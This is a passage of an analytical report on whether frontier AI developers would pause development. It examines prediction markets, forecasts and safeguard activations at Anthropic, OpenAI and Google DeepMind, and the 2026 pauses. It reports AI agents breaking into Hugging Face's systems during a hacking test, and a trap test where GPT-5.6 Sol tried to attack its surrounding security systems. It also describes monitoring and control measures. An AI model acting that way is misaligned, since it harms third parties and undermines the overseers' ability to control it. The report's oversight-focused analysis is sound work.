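Kalshi's contract is so broad that it hardly tests willingness. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a pause in work on any model, or in "any other AI research", is enough if the reason is safety. The terms set no trigger and no minimum length. The Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which holds a copy of the market page, records one trader's complaint in January 2026 that companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. OpenAI's two-week pause seems to satisfy the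 terms, but the market page names The New York Times as the source that verifies the outcome. The traders' forecast of 13% scores 0.76 if the answer is yes and 0.02 if it is no, so whether it looks accurate would depend on a ruling about the contract's wording.

The other Manifold question counts delayed products as well as halted training, so OpenAI's handling of Astra could qualify. But it defines a major company by its market capitalization or revenue, and a company without listed shares strictly has no market capitalization. Polymarket's traders appear to have been a month too early. If the answer was no, their 40% forecast scores 0.16. A question with a December deadline might have had a different result, but it would also have required deciding whether postponing a run that has not begun counts as a pause.

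### Outsiders, employees and leaders

Outside forecasters mostly summarize public evidence. They combine the developer's safety framework, its past behavior and their view of its competitors into a single probability that it would pause. That summary is useful to a legislator, but a higher forecast does not make the developer more trustworthy. Changes in the forecast may be more interesting than its level. If a panel puts the probability of a pause at 30% before a pause drill and 31% afterwards, the panel did not find the drill very informative.

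Outsiders have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is another reason to prefer conditional questions, since a forecaster who expects the trigger far too late can still sensibly judge what a developer would do if it were reached.

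Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as whether managers punish people who delay a launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that some employees signed in the summer, gives no probabilities. An independent organization could ask similar employees to estimate the probability that their own employer would pause for 60 days at a defined trigger. It could keep their names secret and publish only the median and spread of the estimates for each company.

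Some evidence suggests that pooling employees' views can produce accurate forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than those of the companies' experts, although Google's employees tended to be optimistic.

Optimism could seriously distort forecasts about pausing. The LessWrong user who doubted that Anthropic would pause had the impression that many of its employees had not thought about the question and expected the company to be more cautious than was plausible. The employees who had assured another critic that the policy was binding may have been sincere. Anonymity protects employees who want to report bad news, but it does not correct a mistaken belief that a whole company shares. It also lets a disgruntled employee answer 0%,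 or a loyal one 100%, without consequences.

Leaders are the only forecasters who can make their own forecast come true. If a chief executive publicly gives a 90% chance of pausing and then doesn't pause when the trigger is reached, the forecast scores 0.81, and journalists and employees can quote it for years. A public forecast is therefore partly a promise, and it gives the leader another reason to pause. A leader who says 20% has usefully admitted that the developer probably won't pause. Many leaders would probably prefer to say 60%, which would look tolerable whatever happened, or to follow legal advice and give no forecast.

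Leaders' existing statements are mostly too loose to show whether a developer would pause. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which Lifland quotes, gives no probability, and its trigger is a belief held inside the company. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before applying each frontier model to capabilities research is much more precise. It has a fixed length and a clear starting point, so an inspector with access to the company's records could catch Anthropic breaking it. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate, and keeping such a small promise would be little evidence that Anthropic would accept a long pause.

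Comparing forecasts from different people may reveal more than any single forecast. If a chief executive gives a 90% chance that the company would pause and its staff anonymously give 35%, outsiders can't tell who is right, but they have a reason to question that company before any trigger occurs.

### How well do people predict their own sacrifices?

A leader who forecasts a pause is in a similar position to a shopper who says how much they would pay for something without having to buy it. Shoppers tend to overstate the amount, which economists call hypothetical bias. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues,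 2005) found that hypothetical values were on average 2.6 times real ones, but the median ratio was only 1.35 because a few studies found very large exaggeration.

If pauses worked like purchases, a leader who sincerely said they would accept 180 days would actually accept about 133 days at the median ratio, and 60 days at a ratio of three. Nobody has shown that they do. Most of these experiments involved individuals and modest sums, whereas a pause could cost billions and would involve a board, lawyers and investors.

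Psychologists have found a similar gap between intentions and behavior. *Intention–Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did. In a smaller group of studies, mostly on health, 47% of people who intended to act did not, but only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. By analogy, a leader's statement that they would not pause deserves much more trust than a statement that they would.

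Persuasion can strengthen people's intentions more than it changes their behavior. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* On average, the experiments strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed their behavior by only 0.36. A campaign that gets leaders to speak more firmly about pausing may likewise change what they do less than what they say.

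People seem to judge others more accurately than themselves, at least where generosity is involved. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked students about an upcoming charity flower sale. The students estimated that 56% of their peers would buy a flower, while 83% said they would buy one themselves. Only 43% did. It might therefore be worth asking each developer's leaders to forecast whether their competitors would pause, as well as whether their own company would. Rivals have reasons to judge each other harshly, but if they all expected one company to pause and none expected another to, rivalry alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

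### When the condition never arrives

A developer risks little by making a forecast that becomes void if the trigger never occurs, when it expects exactly that. Its leaders can forecast a 95% chance of pausing if an AI escapes and takes over a power grid, and be praised for it, without the forecast ever being scored. One remedy is to ask for forecasts on a range of triggers, starting with events that are likely within a year, such as a confirmed security breach that calls for a halt of several days. Scores on those would at least show whether the leaders' forecasts deserve any trust.

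Readers can also mistake a conditional probability for a causal effect. Suppose half of developers are willing to pause. When dangerous evidence appears, willing developers declare a trigger 80% of the time and pause in 90% of those cases. For unwilling developers, the figures are 20% and 10%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a developer that declares a trigger a 74% chance of pausing. If a regulator made every developer declare a trigger when such evidence appeared, and developers otherwise behaved as before, the pause rate would be 50% rather than 74%, because most of the original declarations came from willing developers.

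The problem becomes worse when a company uses the forecasts to decide what to do. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose. Traders might bet on a developer's revenue if it pauses and, separately, on its revenue if it does not. The market would refund all bets on the option that the company rejected. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that traders can profit from misleading prices if the company always picks the option that looks best. If their bets make a pause look ruinous, the company does not pause, the market refunds those bets, and nobody discovers that the price was wrong.

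*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen and colleagues, 2011) offers an awkward solution. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the market must compensate by increasing payouts for unlikely options. If the company had a 5% chance of pausing, payouts for bets on that option would have to be multiplied by 20. A board facing serious danger would not, and should not, let a lottery decide whether to pause, though it might accept one for a three-day drill.

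### Thin markets and insiders

A market price means most when many informed people have money at stake, but pause markets have few traders and little money. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, reports that trading has grown from millions to billions of dollars a month, but that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's volume. Kalshi's pause market attracted $27,258 in its first 14 months. In early June 2026, ClearMarket, a site that tracks such markets, showed $4 of trading in 24 hours. The Manifold price for Anthropic's commitments fell from 21% to 11% between February and October 2025, while the number of traders stayed at 29.

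Researchers disagree over how easily someone could distort such prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some participants to push a price upward. The other traders allowed for this, and the price remained as accurate as before. But in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 Manifold markets and could still see the effects 60 days later, although markets with more traders were harder to move. A developer that wanted to look willing to pause could probably shift a market with a few dozen traders at little expense.

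Insiders could make the prices more accurate, but Kalshi bars employees of the four developers, and anyone else with important private information, from trading on its pause contract. Without the ban, an employee who had bet against a pause would profit from talking colleagues out of one, and a sudden movement in the price could reveal a security problem before the company had fixed it. According to Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, companies are rushing to stop employees from betting with confidential information. The law firm Katten notes that the US regulator of these markets brought an insider-trading case in April 2026 over contracts related to Nicolás Maduro. Anonymous surveys without payments are a safer way to learn what employees know.

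### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can affect the event it predicts. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes how a Manifold user opened a market in 2023 about an upcoming public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which was organizing the statement, privately asked the user to delete the market because a leak could have weakened the statement's effect. A market on a confidential pause could cause similar trouble by alerting rivals or investors while the company was still deciding.

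Developers may also influence one another's expectations, as they do at intermediate levels of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If respected forecasters give every company a 5% chance of pausing, each has less reason to stop, and the forecasts could help cause the race they predict. A forecast of 80% might give each company more reason to stop, but it could also tempt a less careful one to continue while its competitors waited.

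One way to limit this is to have a custodian keep outsiders' and employees' forecasts sealed until after the trigger. Legislators and job seekers would then lose the early information they wanted, so the custodian might publish a yearly summary but withhold any changes made after an alarm. A leader's forecast should be public from the start, since much of its value comes from making it harder for the leader to continue development instead of pausing.

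## Do lower-tier safeguard activations work as rehearsals?

Developers have already treated several models as dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, though not dangerous enough to require a pause. In these lower-tier activations, the people who would decide on a pause had to judge unclear evidence about a model they wanted to sell. An activation leaves a record of what leaders did, rather than what they said they would do in a discussion exercise or forecast.

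### How an activation resembles a pause

A safeguard activation and a pause begin the same way. Staff test a model and find they can no longer show that it is safe under the existing protections. Someone with authority then has to accept that finding and commit the company to an unwanted expense.

After lower-tier safeguards are activated, the model usually still goes on sale, because the developer can pay for the required safeguards. Suppose a launch is worth $500 million to a developer and the new safeguards cost $50 million. A developer that would never accept a long pause still gains $450 million by installing them. Developers that are willing to pause and developers that aren't would both install the safeguards, so doing so is little evidence of willingness to pause (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

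Activating lower-tier safeguards is an easy test, so a company's refusal to do it would be more informative than a success. To learn much from a successful activation, observers have to look at when the company declared the threshold reached, what it gave up, and whether it changed its rules in the process.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation

In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed only its basic protections (ASL-2). But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold for stricter protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and start improving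 them.

That model, Claude Opus 4, came out on May 22, 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and then use them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models in trials of how much it could help a novice (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic still could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

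The company had less choice about the activation than its word "precautionary" suggests. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment, and they had to share a decision to release the model with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They deserve some credit for admitting that they could not rule out the danger, since the tests were unclear enough that a less careful company might have claimed to rule it out.

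Anthropic could also reverse the decision. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* notes that the company might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That option makes it easier to activate safeguards on weak evidence than to pause on it, because a company can end a pause but can't recover the lost time.

The activation took considerable work. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any access to model weights. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. It also installed classifiers, AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests. But Anthropic did not report any delay to the launch. While the company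 was finalizing the measures, Kaplan told Time, "We really don't want to impact customers." In February 2026, Anthropic described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable.

Anthropic published many details of the new protections, including some of their weaknesses. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls and ways around them. According to Perrigo, Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by nation-states, which ASL-3 did not require it to withstand.

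#### The amendment eight days earlier

On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to put into effect. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to protect its weights against. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

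Anthropic called this a minor revision. It said its main worry about biological weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 security was about automating a junior researcher's work, and there Anthropic was worried about sabotage by the AI itself rather than theft.

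Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If most technical staff could request access, the change was large. Criminals often break into companies through employees' accounts, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against criminals either. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it found that Opus 4 might need it, because otherwise it would have had little reason to change the standard that week.

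*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* partly supports that suspicion. According to Karnofsky, some people interpreted the goal of ASL-3 security in a way that was achievable but not very ambitious, and others in a way that was ambitious but probably not achievable. Anthropic might therefore have been unable to meet a strict reading of the old standard in time. This does not establish a breach, because the policy allowed interim measures and Anthropic may have used them. A dated assessment against the old wording would have settled the matter.

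The new wording has since caused another dispute, over people who work for the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* concluded that Anthropic probably counts those companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, which would exclude the executives from the standard. Its author called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider".

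Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had not fully defined ASL-4 when it released Opus 4. Anthropic answered that it had restructured the policy in October 2024, and that the current version defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. However, it had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a future update. Staff therefore completed ASL-3 without a clear account of what ASL-4 would require, although ASL-4 was more likely to force a pause.

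### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but was taking a precautionary approach. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision was up to its leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

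OpenAI announced the designation and launched the product on the same day, so outsiders could not see whether it had delayed anything. A review from the AI Lab Watch blog, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, noted that this was the first time OpenAI had argued that a model was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI had trained the model to avoid harmful answers, which worked for 88% of the inputs in one test and 97% in another. A separate monitor scored 84% on a third test. The reviewer found OpenAI's account of its security nearly empty and could not tell whether the company was claiming to meet its own High standard.

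The reviewer also questioned the timing. OpenAI had released another model, o3, in April 2025. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on virology questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had not explained why it was confident that o3 could not meaningfully help a novice. Answering expert questions is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, so o3 may have been below the threshold. If it was not, OpenAI was about three months late in declaring that the threshold had been reached.

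GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, received the first High designation for hacking in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card again describes the step as precautionary. This time the company visibly gave something up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale, and kept the riskiest uses for vetted security professionals. OpenAI also sent suspicious requests to an older model, although its *Cyber Safety* guidance predicts that this would affect a very small share of traffic. Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately.

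Five days after the release, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required a second set of safeguards for a model at this level, to prevent the AI itself from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have added them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model with High hacking ability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card.

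This clarification is hard to tell apart from a rule change. OpenAI published it with the model whose release depended on it, and chose the reading that required nothing more of it. OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but it had time to settle the meaning before anything depended on it. Seven months before the clarification, AI Lab Watch had written that it was unclear which abilities would trigger these safeguards, and that OpenAI did not seem to be measuring the most relevant one, autonomy. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly put these protections in place, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

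### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level, which it calls an alert threshold, somewhat below each level of ability that would call for stronger protections. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company is supposed to prepare while it still has time.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for hacking but not the threshold. It thought a revised model might cross the threshold within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. It later reported a warning for weapons knowledge in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and another for hacking in Gemini 3 Pro, which it again judged to be below the threshold. The company released all three models.

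Public warnings can help outsiders see how long a developer has had to prepare. If a developer announces a warning in June and crosses the threshold in December, it has had six months to get ready and can't easily claim surprise. But a warning requires so little of the company that it reveals almost nothing about willingness to pause. A developer can also report for several generations in a row that a model has reached the warning level but not the threshold. Those reports may be accurate, but to check them, outsiders would need to know beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold.

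The warnings are also less useful if they come late. According to Lovely, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model in the spring of 2025, and the first version had few details. Customers were already using the model by then, so nobody outside the company could have used the report to argue for delaying the release.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

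In April 2026, Anthropic went further than it had with ASL-3 and withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. It cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

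This was not strictly a lower-tier activation, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic had only promised to keep assessing the ability and to consider phased releases for models that had it. The restriction therefore seems to have been a choice by the company's leaders rather than the result of an if-then rule. That makes it better evidence of their judgment at the time, but worse evidence that they would follow a rule they disliked.

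About two months later, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had lost two months of general sales during a close race, a larger sacrifice than any it reported for ASL-3. But it could keep using Mythos Preview for its own research, and selected customers also had access. Restricting the model may also have been good publicity, because saying that a model is too powerful to release advertises its capabilities.

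Smith, in *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP*, reports an argument from LessWrong that Anthropic gave its model Mythos to launch partners weeks before announcing it publicly, but did not publish a discussion of its risks that the company's policy required. The article is an AI-generated summary of a single post, so it is weak evidence. On May 26, Anthropic released version 3.3 of the policy, which "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Anthropic did not connect this change to Mythos, but it came within two months of the model's release and concerned the same kind of disclosure. An observer should therefore compare the old and new wording before deciding whether Anthropic kept its promise.

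Anthropic also strengthened outside scrutiny during those weeks. Version 3.2, from April 29, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### Which features are informative?

Four features of an activation say something about how a developer might act at a real trigger. The table compares the cases on each.

| Case | Declared on uncertain evidence? | Delayed or limited the launch? | Kept the rule unchanged? | Admitted shortfalls? |
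|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, 2025 | Yes | No delay reported | No, narrowed it eight days earlier | Yes, including exceptions to its controls |
| OpenAI, biology, 2025 | Yes, but perhaps one model late | No delay reported | No change reported at launch | Little detail on security |
| OpenAI, hacking, 2026 | Yes | Limited some access | Disputed, because it clarified an ambiguous rule at launch | Admitted ambiguity, but not a breach |
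| Google DeepMind, warnings, 2025 | Declared warnings, but not the threshold | No delay reported | No change linked to the warnings | Said it needed to speed up its safeguards |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | No formal threshold | Withheld general release for about two months | Changed its disclosure rules the next month | Alleged failure to publish a required discussion |

A willingness to declare a threshold on uncertain evidence is useful because a real trigger will probably be unclear too. A developer that insists on proof may not pause until it is too late. But the first such declaration is more informative than the fifth, because once a company has the safeguards, applying them to another model requires little work and no difficult decision. OpenAI repeated its explanation almost word for word in the *GPT-5* system card a few weeks after ChatGPT agent. By August 2026, according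 to its *GPT-5.6 August update*, it was treating models released to free and paying users as High in both biology and hacking.

Delay is the feature of a safeguard activation that most resembles a pause. Under the earlier assumption about how long developers would wait, accepting a one-week pause would raise the estimated chance that a company would accept a 180-day pause from 25% to about 35%. Accepting a 60-day pause would raise it to 61%. Withholding Mythos Preview for 60 days should raise it much less, because research could continue, which made the sacrifice much smaller. An activation that causes no delay leaves the estimate at 25%.

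Keeping a rule unchanged matters most when the rule is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic's insider amendment is worrying mainly because of its timing. The same change, with the same explanation, would have looked routine a year earlier. A developer that believes a rule is mistaken could meet the old standard for one launch and amend it afterwards. If it can't meet the old standard, it could say so publicly and explain why it is going ahead. Either would give outsiders better evidence of how the developer treats inconvenient rules.

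Admitting shortfalls is some evidence that a developer is willing to pause, because an unwilling developer has more to hide. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model may appear less dangerous than it is, so the company could have failed to declare that a threshold had been reached. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low, and the disclosure did it little harm. An admission that obliged the developer to postpone a launch would be stronger evidence.

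### Practice at pausing, or at avoiding a pause?

Supporters of these frameworks can point to new staff and habits. Karnofsky helped write Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and says that gathering everything in one place showed where the company was weakest. Afterwards, when colleagues proposed exempting a customer or loosening a classifier, somebody would often object that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. That habit would be valuable during a pause, when managers would regularly ask for exemptions.

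Some of the new security measures would also help a company that has paused, which needs to stop anyone from copying or secretly using the half-trained model. Requiring two people to approve access would make both harder to do. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, and described this as a step toward keeping the weights on an isolated network if that becomes necessary.

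OpenAI's safeguards have improved with use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. When OpenAI later designated Astra as Critical, the company already had monitoring and a restricted-access system to build on.

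The same figures can also be read less favorably, as evidence that OpenAI's standard for "sufficient" safeguards was flexible. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol as adequately protected when the model itself refused only 59% of those requests. Other layers, such as classifiers, may have stopped most of the rest, so the release was not necessarily reckless. Mowshowitz similarly objects to Anthropic's current policy on the grounds that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the matter is important enough to it.

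Much of what these companies practiced also helps them avoid pausing. They learned to send risky requests to a weaker model, restrict access to trusted customers and block a narrow range of conversations, all of which allow a product to launch. That is an achievement, because a company should not pause if it can make a model safe in a less disruptive way. But leaders have repeatedly found a safeguard that was good enough, and they will look for one again at a trigger where none may exist. None of the safeguard activations in 2025 gave them practice telling customers and investors that a model would not be released.

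If the activations had prepared companies to pause, we would expect them to accept larger sacrifices at higher levels. If companies had mainly learned to declare their safeguards sufficient, we would expect them to loosen the rules as the requirements became harder to meet. Both have happened. Anthropic told Time in 2025 that it aimed to be able to deter nation-state attackers by the time it needed ASL-4. Nine months later, it stopped treating such requirements as conditions for continuing alone, but two months after that, it withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, but also said it would rewrite its framework.

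The evidence that activations built capacity is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about willingness to pause is weak and mixed. If Karnofsky is right that ASL-3's protections against misuse were achievable and ASL-4's were not, success at ASL-3 was not a good guide to what would happen at ASL-4. Companies will work hard to meet a safety requirement if they can do so without pausing, but a pause trigger applies only when they have not met the requirement.

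### How a developer could game an activation

The easiest way for a developer to avoid a pause is to choose when to declare that it has reached the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Earlier, when it had similar difficulty ruling out the biological threshold, Anthropic activated the safeguards.

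Declaring that it had reached this threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it was controlling the risk that a model would pursue goals of its own. The company did much of that work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. This may have been nearly as good for safety as a declaration, but it left outsiders without a clear record that the company had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy.

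Observers can limit this tactic by keeping their own record of dates. They could note when a developer's model first achieved a result that later led the company, or a competitor, to declare that a threshold had been reached, and then measure the time until the developer's own declaration. A gap of a few weeks is normal because careful testing takes time. If every gap ends on the day the safeguards are ready, the developer is probably delaying its declarations until then.

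A record of always having safeguards ready on time can suggest that a developer delays declaring thresholds until it is ready. If an honest developer declared each threshold as soon as the evidence called for it, and had its safeguards ready 70% of the time, it would be ready for three thresholds in a row only 34% of the time. A developer that always waited until it was ready would have a perfect record. An observer who initially considered both kinds of developer equally likely should therefore, after three on-time activations, think there is about a 74% chance that the developer is waiting.

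That inference fails if the developer prepared unusually early. If an honest developer has a 95% chance of being ready each time, it has an 86% chance of activating its safeguards on time in all three cases, so a perfect record is barely evidence against it. Anthropic has a good defense because it published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. An observer should therefore ask for dated plans and progress reports, which would be harder to produce for a developer that had just postponed its declaration.

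A developer can also redefine the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level originally described, called for ASL-3. It may well have been right, since it had little experience when it wrote the first version. But such changes are easiest to trust when the developer makes them before it has test results from the model they would affect. An outside assessor could check this by comparing when staff first proposed the change with when the tests were run.

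Finally, a developer might be too quick to declare that a model has reached a threshold. A company whose safeguards are already finished can call each new model potentially dangerous, which gives it a reputation for caution and advertises the model's power. Observers should therefore give little credit for a declaration that doesn't affect the launch. A better rehearsal would be an activation in which the developer found that one safeguard wasn't ready and postponed the release until it was, without changing the requirement after testing began.

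## What did the pauses and delays of 2026 show?

OpenAI came close to this kind of rehearsal in August 2026, when it held Astra back until it had strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic also stopped several kinds of work during the year, and in November it postponed training its next model. Both companies already had published rules and a record of safeguard activations, and forecasters had been betting on whether they would pause. These events are therefore a first chance to check how well such evidence predicts a pause.

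### OpenAI, July to September

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI reported that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. Astra was not involved.

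OpenAI described its response in posts on August 7, August 18 and September 1. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| Probably by August 4 | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | The break-in |
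| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The threshold |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs were still on hold | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
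| September 3 | Published Astra's system card, which it had promised for the launch | The release |

Fortune (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The dates suggest that the Critical threshold did not cause the pause, although Fortune also reported that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached it. OpenAI was already writing about the pause in the past tense on August 18, so it probably began by August 4, and the company did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of August 6. In its September post, OpenAI said it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its systems.

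The threshold led OpenAI to pause only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. By August 18 it had moved some of Astra's training and evaluation to the new environments, giving priority to safety research. It also kept training at a smaller scale, so Astra's development slowed but never stopped completely.

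The largest run was on hold for more than two weeks. It was meant for future versions of Astra, so the delay affected the next product rather than the one about to go on sale. It isn't clear whether OpenAI interrupted the run or started it late; interrupting it would have been a larger sacrifice. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September it wrote of having "restarted" it.

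#### What made Astra Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that the model could take over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and could give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

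The company began restricting Astra at the "cannot rule out" stage, 25 days before it reached a firm finding, although it could have waited for proof. In earlier activations, developers had also declared thresholds reached on unclear evidence, but doing so usually disrupted little of their work. This time the declaration delayed research as well as a launch, which makes it the best evidence so far that a written threshold can make a frontier developer stop something it wants to do.

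#### How the halt ended

OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to restart the large run. In its posts, it does not mention needing any outsider's approval. On August 18, it had said that it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight, but it did not publish a score that would count as enough.

OpenAI later published some encouraging evidence. It turned the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the July break-in into a trap, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI cautioned in a September 9 correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. *Anthropic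 Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that Astra was also harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. Monitoring was one of the safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened before going ahead.

The pause also led to two lasting changes, the 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts and much wider monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Now detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and any tool use by Astra.

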